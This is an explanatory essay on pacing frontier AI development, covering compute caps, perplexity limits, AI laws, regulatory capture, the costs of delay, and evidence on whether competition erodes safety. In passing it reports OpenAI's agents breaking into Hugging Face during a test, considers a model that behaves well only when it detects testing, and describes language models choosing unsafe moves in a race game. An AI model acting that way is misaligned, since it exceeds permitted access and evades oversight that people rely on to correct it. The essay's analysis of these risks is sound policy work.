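Regulators can avoid difficult judgements about safety by limiting something that inspectors can count. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, rather than use Amodei's thresholds. Chips need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so a large stock of them is hard to hide.

It is harder to see what the chips are doing, because companies can use the same ones to answer customers' questions and to run experiments. Inspectors would need records of how a company divides its computing power, and probably someone inside the company to check those records. A fixed cap also weakens over time. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computation, the same chips do twice as much useful work. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee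 who makes this objection to relying on computing power and sees more promise in the measure Pachocki proposed in November.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

That measure is perplexity. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers take a text the model has never seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each actual next token. The model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model that gave the correct token a 50% chance every time would score about 0.69.

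Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that later training mainly puts it to use. Tracking a single score for how well models predict text would then show how fast the AI underlying different products was advancing. OpenAI has published its scores on a fixed sample of its own internal code. The middle column below converts them into the equivalent constant probability, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

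| Log-perplexity | Chance given to the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

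Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the last row of the table is a forecast, not his proposed limit. He has not named a limit or said who would verify that companies were respecting it.

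Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different training data and test texts. Perplexity does not translate directly into success at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Letting a model reason at length before it answers also makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stop just short of the limit and keep making its systems more powerful through later training. He also says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, so a threshold could come too late.

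Some of these problems look fixable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens are twice as long, its score per token will be about twice as high even if it predicts the text equally well. Testers can correct for this by calculating the score per character instead. A public body could keep a secret test text and have embedded evaluators run it at every company. Without a common test like this, OpenAI's scores mainly show how its own models have improved.

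Its openness could also backfire, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, unless the scores come with a limit that every company has to respect.

### What binds anyone in December 2026

Existing measures mostly require companies to disclose things, and only the European one includes a clear power to keep a model off the market.

| Measure | What it asks for | Can it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
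| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, a report on each new frontier model, prompt notice of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Not directly |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A published safety framework and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports and security | It can keep a model off the European market |
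| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | No |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | A hotline for reporting AI incidents and further talks | No |

California's law requires a large developer to follow its own framework as well as publish it, so the state could enforce a promise to pause if the framework included one. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so the law also gives developers a motive to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in under seven minutes at its current rate. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

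The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2.4 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers could make a careless release expensive, but they would not necessarily stop a company in California from training a model and using it to build another.

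The White House accord, which President Trump signed with six technology companies, covers more of what happens inside the companies. According to Amodei, it calls for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Because it is voluntary, it gives a company little assurance that a rival won't later ignore it.

The American government has shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool for restricting sales abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of intervention less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It also makes planning hard for developers, who can't tell in advance what will get a model blocked or whether their rivals will be treated the same way.

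Congress has not passed such a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its current text would bar states from adding new obligations for developers in those three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to let stronger state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, which may help her. But a law limited to those three areas would omit the waiting period and the capability thresholds, the parts of Amodei's plan that would slow developers down.

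The channel between the United States and China is weaker still. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks might lead to something more. But the channel doesn't oblige either country to slow down or admit inspectors, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to find out whether the other was slowing down.

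## The view that holding back does more harm than good

Some people argue that America should not slow down at all, because neither the United States nor China can be sure that the other is slowing down. Others distrust the companies that want to help write the rules, worry about patients who would wait longer for a cure, or believe that competition already makes AI safer. Few people hold all of these positions. In September 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor and former chief White House adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he objected to their asking for regulation first.

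### Whether slowing down gives away the lead

When Amodei called for pacing that month, President Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) describes Trump's fear that tighter safety rules would cost America its lead over China. His administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), had argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain wealth and security. On this view, if America held back, others would still build dangerous AI, and an authoritarian government would be more likely to build it first.

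The administration does sometimes want developers to hold back. It made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June, and Ramzanali and Lenhart write that it also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. It seems to object more to a general slowdown than to holding back a particular model that alarms it.

Amodei shares this fear, but he proposes slowing down by less than the lead over competitors. That leaves little time for a delay. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he called even Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close.

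Suppose the American lead equals nine months of ordinary progress, and American developers work at half speed for a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they gain six months and the lead falls to three. But if half of their progress comes from copying American models and methods, that half also slows to half speed, and the lead falls only to six months. With a lead of two months and no copying, Chinese developers would catch up after four months.

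The argument depends on how long the lead is and how much the followers rely on the leaders, and neither is well known. According to Hot Air, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Astra was about two months old by then, which suggests a shorter lead than Amodei's 6 to 12 months, though American companies may have much stronger unreleased systems. If copying matters a lot, racing ahead also speeds China up.

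The evidence about what China wants is mixed. Hot Air mentions a road map towards full recursive self-improvement that 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities posted in September, but also an official Chinese safety framework that warns about AI accelerating its own development. A lead also helps only if the winner can control what it builds, so it hardly matters which country wins if none of them can.

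### Rules that protect the companies asking for them

Sacks's main complaint is regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few firms each have a lot at stake in a rule and will spend heavily to shape it, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to oppose it. Stigler concluded that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that protection from new competitors is one of the most valuable things they can get. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses the same example against Anthropic.

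In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His best evidence came a year later, in a draft bill that he says Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating in Congress. The draft defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it. It sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs (single steps of arithmetic), but today's leading models take about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A start-up that trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOPs this year, and doubled that every year, would cross the draft's threshold in a little over three years.

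Sacks calls compliance expenses "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", in a post quoted by Ya Libnan. If compliance cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.01% of its current revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend half of its revenue. Sacks also expects delays. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing the proposed testing body to the DMV, the American office where drivers wait in line for their licences. Fortune (2026) objected that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That doesn't really answer Stigler's argument, because an industry can thrive while its regulator keeps newcomers out.

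Amodei gave a better reply in an August post, where he said Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that the testing he wants would be lighter for models behind the frontier. The exemption is less complete than he suggests, since a smaller company whose model passes 10²⁶ FLOPs must still publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. But he is right that pacing would be a strange way to protect a leader, because it would hold back the best models while others caught up.

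The charge of capture therefore fits the 10²⁵ line much better than it fits the waiting period or the capability thresholds. Sacks comes close to accepting this. In October he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Whether the charge holds depends on which companies the final text covers. Raising the line as the frontier advances and exempting small companies would meet most of his objection. But this could leave a risk unaddressed, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

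A regulator could also abuse its power without any help from the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei had partly answered this in his August post, arguing that fair procedures can spread power out, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. This is a reason to write clear criteria and a right of appeal into the law, both of which were missing from the informal deals of June 2026.

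Sacks's own alternative has a problem too, because an agreement between two firms as dominant as Anthropic and OpenAI could break the Sherman Act. He tells them that they are a duopoly and should simply "agree not to build" superintelligence, and he denies that they need any relief from antitrust law.

### What a bad motive would prove

Much of this quarrel is about whether Amodei is sincere. A slowdown would benefit the leading companies. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests that it could prevent stricter laws, keep smaller and Chinese rivals from catching up, and give the companies time to earn back what they have spent. If progress was about to stall anyway, a safety pause would also give them a convenient way to explain the stall to the public.

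A self-serving proposal can still be a good one. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them in every home, but the law may still save lives. A sincere person can also propose a law that shuts out newcomers, as Sacks himself has pointed out. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him allowing that Anthropic's motives might be ideological and adding that "regardless" its plan would be a form of capture, since big companies would gain from it. Albergotti's judgment that Anthropic's leaders aren't faking their fears may therefore be right, but it would not refute Sacks. If motives did settle the matter, they would also weaken Sacks's case, because he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes.

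A company's motives do matter when the public has to take its word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that the only evidence for the original date of Anthropic's next training run, and for its delay, comes from Anthropic's own documents. Similarly, the only evidence for most claims about the dangers of an unreleased model comes from its developer. Sceptics have good reason to want independent evidence, but that is an argument for giving outsiders access, which Amodei also wants.

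Distrust of the companies can lead to the opposite conclusion from Sacks's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, so he doubts that the industry should police itself. But it is hard to find somebody else who can. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* attributes regulatory capture partly to lawmakers' lack of expertise, which leads them to rely on advice from the firms they are trying to regulate. A government with its own AI specialists would be harder to capture.

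### When a year of delay is worth its cost

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. Amodei accepts much of the premise that delay causes deaths. His September essay predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

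He still wants to slow down, and a simple comparison shows how both men could be reasoning correctly. Let *B* be the benefit people lose if AI arrives a year later, *L* what a catastrophe would destroy, and Δ*p* the amount by which the extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe. Delay is worthwhile when

Δ*p* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths in the world. This table shows how much a year's delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe to prevent as many deaths as it allowed.

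| Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Impossible, even if delay removed all the risk |
| 100 million | 10 percentage points |
| 8 billion | 0.125 percentage points |

On these numbers, someone who thinks the worst case is a terrible accident should oppose delay, while someone who fears extinction should accept it for a fairly small gain in safety. Counting people not yet born makes the difference far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if all future lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

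How much risk is worth accepting also depends on the kind of benefit. The economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, so they should not accept much risk for it. But if AI also cures diseases, Jones finds that they should accept considerably more risk, because longer lives are worth a lot even to people who are already rich.

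None of this establishes how much risk a year of delay would remove, and whether to delay depends more on that than on the size of the risk. If there were a 50% chance of extinction and delay did nothing to lower it, waiting a year would lead to 10 million deaths and save nobody. That would be a reason to abandon the technology or to proceed with it, but not to wait. If the chance of extinction were 10% and each year of safety work removed a third of the remaining risk, the first year would remove 3.3 percentage points, and delay would be worthwhile for nine years. If each year removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk, the first would remove 0.1 points, and even one year of delay would not be worthwhile.

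Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little, which implies that Δ*p* was small then. He argues for pacing now because he thinks it has grown. Gan's model assumes that Δ*p* is high, but nobody has measured it. The best evidence of its size would be the record of safety research done during a real delay. Δ*p* could even be negative if the careful developers waited and a careless one took the lead.

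A slowdown may also do less harm than it seems. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and if clinical trials hold up a new drug, AI that arrives a year later may delay the drug by less than a year.

### Whether competition already makes AI safer

Sacks doesn't think the companies would sacrifice much. He argues that unpredictable models already do worse in the market, that a damaging cyberattack would expose their makers to huge lawsuits, and that after the break-in at Hugging Face it is "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. In September, Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown for much the same reason.

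*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, provides a fuller case. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work around a new invention. People would then discover most faults while the damage was still small, and could correct them before relying on AI for anything critical. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, which is the most important number in the inequality above.

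Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restriction. Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm, whichever system causes it. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Restriction means confining the most powerful AI to a few trusted developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not enforce restriction for long as training gets cheaper. They also think it would leave everyone depending on a few companies whose failures would spread widely. They do support some rules, including requirements for transparency and incident reporting.

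The best reply is that a frontier developer uses its newest model before anyone else. If that model helps to build its successor, the danger can grow inside the company before hospitals and banks adopt the technology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no customer involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this fault came to light while it was small, and that OpenAI has since promised closer outside scrutiny.

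To decide between them, we would need to know whether small failures reliably come before large ones with the same cause. Suppose a fault is 99 times as likely to appear first in a minor accident as in a catastrophe, and that developers always fix it after the minor one. The chance of getting a warning in time is then 99% for each fault. If developers create 50 such faults over the years, the chance that at least one of them first appears in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The odds are worse for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because its minor accidents may never happen. Incident reports from every developer would show how often milder failures have preceded serious ones.

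## Does competition make developers less careful? Experiments and other industries

The five views disagree about four matters of fact:

- whether competition makes developers less careful
- whether promises and pauses survive competitive pressure
- whether restraint has worked for earlier technologies
- whether careful practice would be enough if every developer adopted it

Sacks expects market competition to hurt developers whose AI is unreliable, while the pessimists expect it to hurt those who are cautious. Nobody can observe the same AI industry both with and without competition, so the evidence comes from laboratory games and from industries where competition varied between places or changed over time.

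### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw each other's choice. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

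Players also earned a little in each round. When both chose the safe move, each earned 1 point, and when both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. When they chose differently, the player who made the unsafe move earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

Unsafe moves made the winner more likely to suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made three unsafe moves out of nine faced a 20% chance. Losers faced no risk of a setback. The table gives one player's average earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

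| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always safe against a rival who makes one unsafe move | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players do far better if both always play safe than if both always play unsafe. But a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who makes none, and even at the highest risk level it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The rival can then catch up with an unsafe move of its own, so both players can become reckless through a series of moves that each seem to carry little risk.

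Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Their two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time at both risk levels. Players who faced a maximum risk of 10% chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in more than the risk they faced.

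The findings about rivalry come from unplanned analyses. Among players whose own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607 on a logarithmic scale). At those odds, a player who would choose the unsafe move half the time after a rival's safe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an unsafe one. In the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may come from pairs in which both players were aggressive throughout, rather than from players reacting to each other.

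The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead cut a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter when both players had just played safe. The effect was no longer statistically clear when the researchers left out what each player had done in the first round. After a player had made an unsafe move, being ahead seemed, if anything, to make another more likely.

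The players were ordinary adults playing for a few pounds, and their setbacks hurt nobody else, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often a company would cut corners. The game can show that people who don't especially like risk will take risks when a small lead wins everything. It also suggests that carelessness spreads from one player to another. Care would then spread too, since a safe move makes a safe reply more likely, and a race to the top depends on this. But the players could see every move, while a company often can't tell how carefully its rival trained a model.

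The game cannot measure the effect of competition itself, because every player had one rival and the same prize to win. Measuring that effect would have required a comparison group, perhaps one that played alone or for a much smaller prize. Some players may simply have enjoyed gambling.

### Language models in the same race

If AI agents take over more of the work of developing AI, how they behave in a race could matter too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and its Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano made them 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

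These percentages are a poor guide to which company's AI is safer, because they depend so heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told a model to act as a very cautious executive or a very bold one, the share of unsafe moves differed by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used AI agents in a race would therefore have a lot of control over how cautious they were. Among the human players, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

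Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which is the closest either study comes to varying the amount of competition. The share of unsafe moves did not rise steadily with the number of players. It was 16%, 27% and 22% for GPT-5-nano, and 84%, 87% and 84% for GPT-5.4-nano. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

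It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested another small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model like that could produce a believable series of moves without following the race.

### Customers who want a lenient inspector

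Some real industries allow a clearer comparison of firms with many rivals and firms with few than either game does. New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages, at a price the state sets. The driver usually wants the car to pass even if its emissions are too high, and the garage wants the driver to come back for repairs.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within a fifth of a mile. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times this effect. The result held after the researchers adjusted for each car's model,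 age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

Garages in crowded areas might differ from others in some way that has nothing to do with competition, but three further comparisons make this less likely:

- Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make them more lenient.
- The rules made cheating harder for cars built from 2001 onwards. For those cars, competition had almost no effect, while for older ones each rival added about 0.25 percentage points to the pass rate.
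- Garages in their first year of testing, which had few regular customers, reacted to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.

Competition may have had a similar effect on carmakers. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected when they were being tested and changed how the engine ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a later study that compared carmakers' emissions with the competition they faced and found more cheating where competition was stronger. In both cases, people who had no part in the sale breathed the exhaust.

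### The same reform, with and without fixed prices

English hospitals show that competition can also save lives. In 2006 the government began to let patients choose where to have planned treatment, and it paid hospitals a fixed price for each procedure. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many potential rivals nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition, without any increase in spending. A market that was 10% less concentrated, on a standard index, had about 3% fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack.

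Critics of this research, including Allyson Pollock, pointed out that people having heart attacks don't shop around for a hospital, so choice could not have saved them directly. Competition might still have made managers run the whole hospital better, and deaths also fell among patients in general. The link between competition and fewer deaths is plausible, though less direct than the one between a driver and a lenient garage.

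An earlier English experiment had the opposite result. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and negotiated prices with them. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times but more deaths after heart attacks. Buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times, but hospitals' death rates were not public. Hospitals appear to have shortened waiting times by letting less visible parts of care get worse.

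Fixed prices helped after 2006 because hospitals could no longer attract patients by charging less and had to offer something else patients valued. Fixed prices don't always help, though, since the New York garages had them too. Unlike a patient, who suffers from bad treatment, a driver benefits from a lenient test, and that is one of the few things a garage can offer when it can't charge less.

### Firms with less to lose

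Competition can also affect safety through profits, even if customers never ask for less care. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether a bad financial year led to more accidents the next year. She accounted for the length of an airline's flights, its experience and where it flew. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an average airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

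The connection between profit and safety also appeared when she compared each airline with its own record over time, so it isn't only because some airlines have managers who are good at both. It seemed strongest among the smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear effect, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely.

Rose measured profit rather than competition, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions. American airlines gained much more freedom to set fares and choose routes in 1978. In another paper, Rose describes the fear that their good safety record had depended on the old rules, under which they competed on service because they could not compete on price. Her accident data show no rise in risk after the change. If tighter margins made some airlines less careful, better technology and continued safety regulation more than made up for it.

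However, a later study of 133 American airlines, covering 1990 to 2007, found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Airlines were apparently most at risk when they were close to a target and a small saving might be enough to meet it. An AI company a few weeks from a promised release could be similarly tempted to cut back on safety, even if it is in no financial trouble.

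Economists have long debated whether competition makes banks less careful. Suppose a bank can make a loan that has an 80% chance of earning it $30 million and a 20% chance of destroying the bank. The expected gain is $24 million, which equals a 20% chance of losing $120 million, so the loan is worth making only if the bank's future profits are worth less than $120 million. A bank protected from competition might expect future profits worth $200 million and refuse. If new rivals reduce that to $100 million, it will accept, particularly since its depositors are insured by the government and have little reason to object.

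American states had been relaxing rules that protected banks from competitors, and Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that this made a banking licence less valuable. Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that the depositors with money at stake thought them safer.

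*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) challenged the theory by including borrowers' decisions in its model. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and a business paying a high interest rate may take bigger risks to afford it, so more of the bank's loans go bad. With enough competition, rates fall and borrowers can be more cautious. The paper shows that competition could, in theory, make banks either riskier or safer, but because it offers a model and not a measurement, it doesn't show that Keeley misread his data.

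Keeley's half of the argument applies more easily to AI, because AI companies choose much of the risk themselves. It fits the earlier point that a struggling company has less to lose from a disaster than a profitable one. The airline and garage studies partly support this, since the effects were strongest among smaller airlines and new garages. The developers most likely to become less careful under competition may therefore be the ones trying to catch up, which receive less attention than Anthropic and OpenAI.

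### Which of these industries AI resembles

| Industry | Can buyers judge the care taken? | Who suffers from too little? | Prices | More competition went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | They see the result and want a pass | People who breathe the air | Fixed | Less care |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | Patients | Negotiated | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Fixed | Fewer deaths |
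| American airlines | They see crashes, not maintenance | Passengers, crew and the airline | Free after 1978 | No rise in accidents |
| American banks | Insured depositors have little reason to try | The insurer and the wider economy | Increasingly free | A disputed effect on risk |

Competition seems to improve safety when unsafe products would harm the buyers themselves and buyers can tell which firms' products are safe. Otherwise it rewards firms for spending less on safety or for giving buyers products that harm other people, and AI has examples of both.

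An AI agent that deletes a company's files or gives a bank's clients wrong answers hurts the business that pays for it. That business usually finds out and can switch to another developer. Competition should therefore make developers more careful about faults like these, as Sacks and Zuckerberg say. Businesses that buy AI in large quantities can also run their own tests before they sign a contract.

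Safeguards against biological weapons are closer to the emissions test. Most victims of an attack would not be customers, while the safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests from biologists, who may then switch to a less strict competitor. More openness might not help. New York's drivers knew what they were getting, so telling customers which model has the weakest safeguards could send some of them towards it. The information would have to reach people with a reason to object, such as regulators, insurers or the public.

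None of the five cases closely resembles the danger that a developer loses control of an unreleased model. Customers can't see the model, and everybody would bear the harm, including the developer. The closest comparison is perhaps with airline crews, who share the passengers' danger and know more than they do about the maintenance. Rose notes that a safer airline may be able to pay lower wages for this reason. AI researchers are in a similar position, so competition for researchers could more plausibly lead to a race to the top than competition for customers, at least for this kind of risk.

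The AI market is worryingly similar to the market for English hospitals in the 1990s. AI companies set their own prices, so one that spends less on safety can charge less or buy more computing power. Customers can compare prices, speed and test scores in a few minutes, but they learn little about how a company trains or guards its models.

The effects in these studies are much smaller than some theoretical models of races predict. Competition led New York garages to pass a few more cars that should have failed, and airlines had slightly more accidents in poor financial years. On this evidence, a close contest between Anthropic and OpenAI would reduce their care somewhat but not remove most of it.

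However, all of these industries had safety rules and inspectors. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010 and took away 66 licences. Frontier AI has far less of either, so competition could do more damage there. A slight loss of care could also matter more in AI, because a single bad model might cause a catastrophe, whereas a polluting car only adds a little to the smog.

None of the field studies measured firms' willingness to delay either. A garage doesn't gain a lasting lead by finishing a test first, and an airline that grounds a plane for repairs loses some fares but keeps its place in the industry. The laboratory race is a closer match for AI development with a single winner, because its winner takes nearly everything, and its players chose speed more often than not. If AI does have a single winner, the modest effects in other industries are therefore best treated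 as a lower estimate of how much competition reduces care.

If AI followed the same pattern as the garages, reducing the number of developers would probably not help much. A garage's first nearby rival made the most difference, so going from five competitors to two would leave much of the pressure in place. Stricter tests helped more. Where the rules made cheating difficult, competition hardly affected the results, even though the garages had the same rivals and their customers still wanted to pass.

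## Have AI companies kept their safety promises under pressure?

For most of the past decade, nobody had power over AI companies similar to New York's power to take away the licence of a garage that cheated. The companies' safety promises are therefore a fairly direct test of whether competing developers stay careful without inspectors. Most of the promises are easy to trace because the companies published them in dated documents and later published the replacements.

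### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the boldest promise, and one of the oldest, in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

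A believable promise of this kind could reduce the pressure to race, since a developer that expects to join the winner loses less by coming second. Altman still cited the clause in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). But in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without it, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean the company would no longer step aside. The charter still contained the clause in June, so OpenAI seems to have stopped repeating the promise without withdrawing it.

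Altman came closest to giving a reason in a blog post from the same month. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and concluded that developers should share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That is an argument against helping any single project win, however careful it is.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI has broken the promise. By late 2026, a rival that described itself as obsessed with safety was about level with OpenAI, and the two were competing harder than ever. But the charter lets OpenAI decide which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI, and the company could reasonably answer either question in its own favour.

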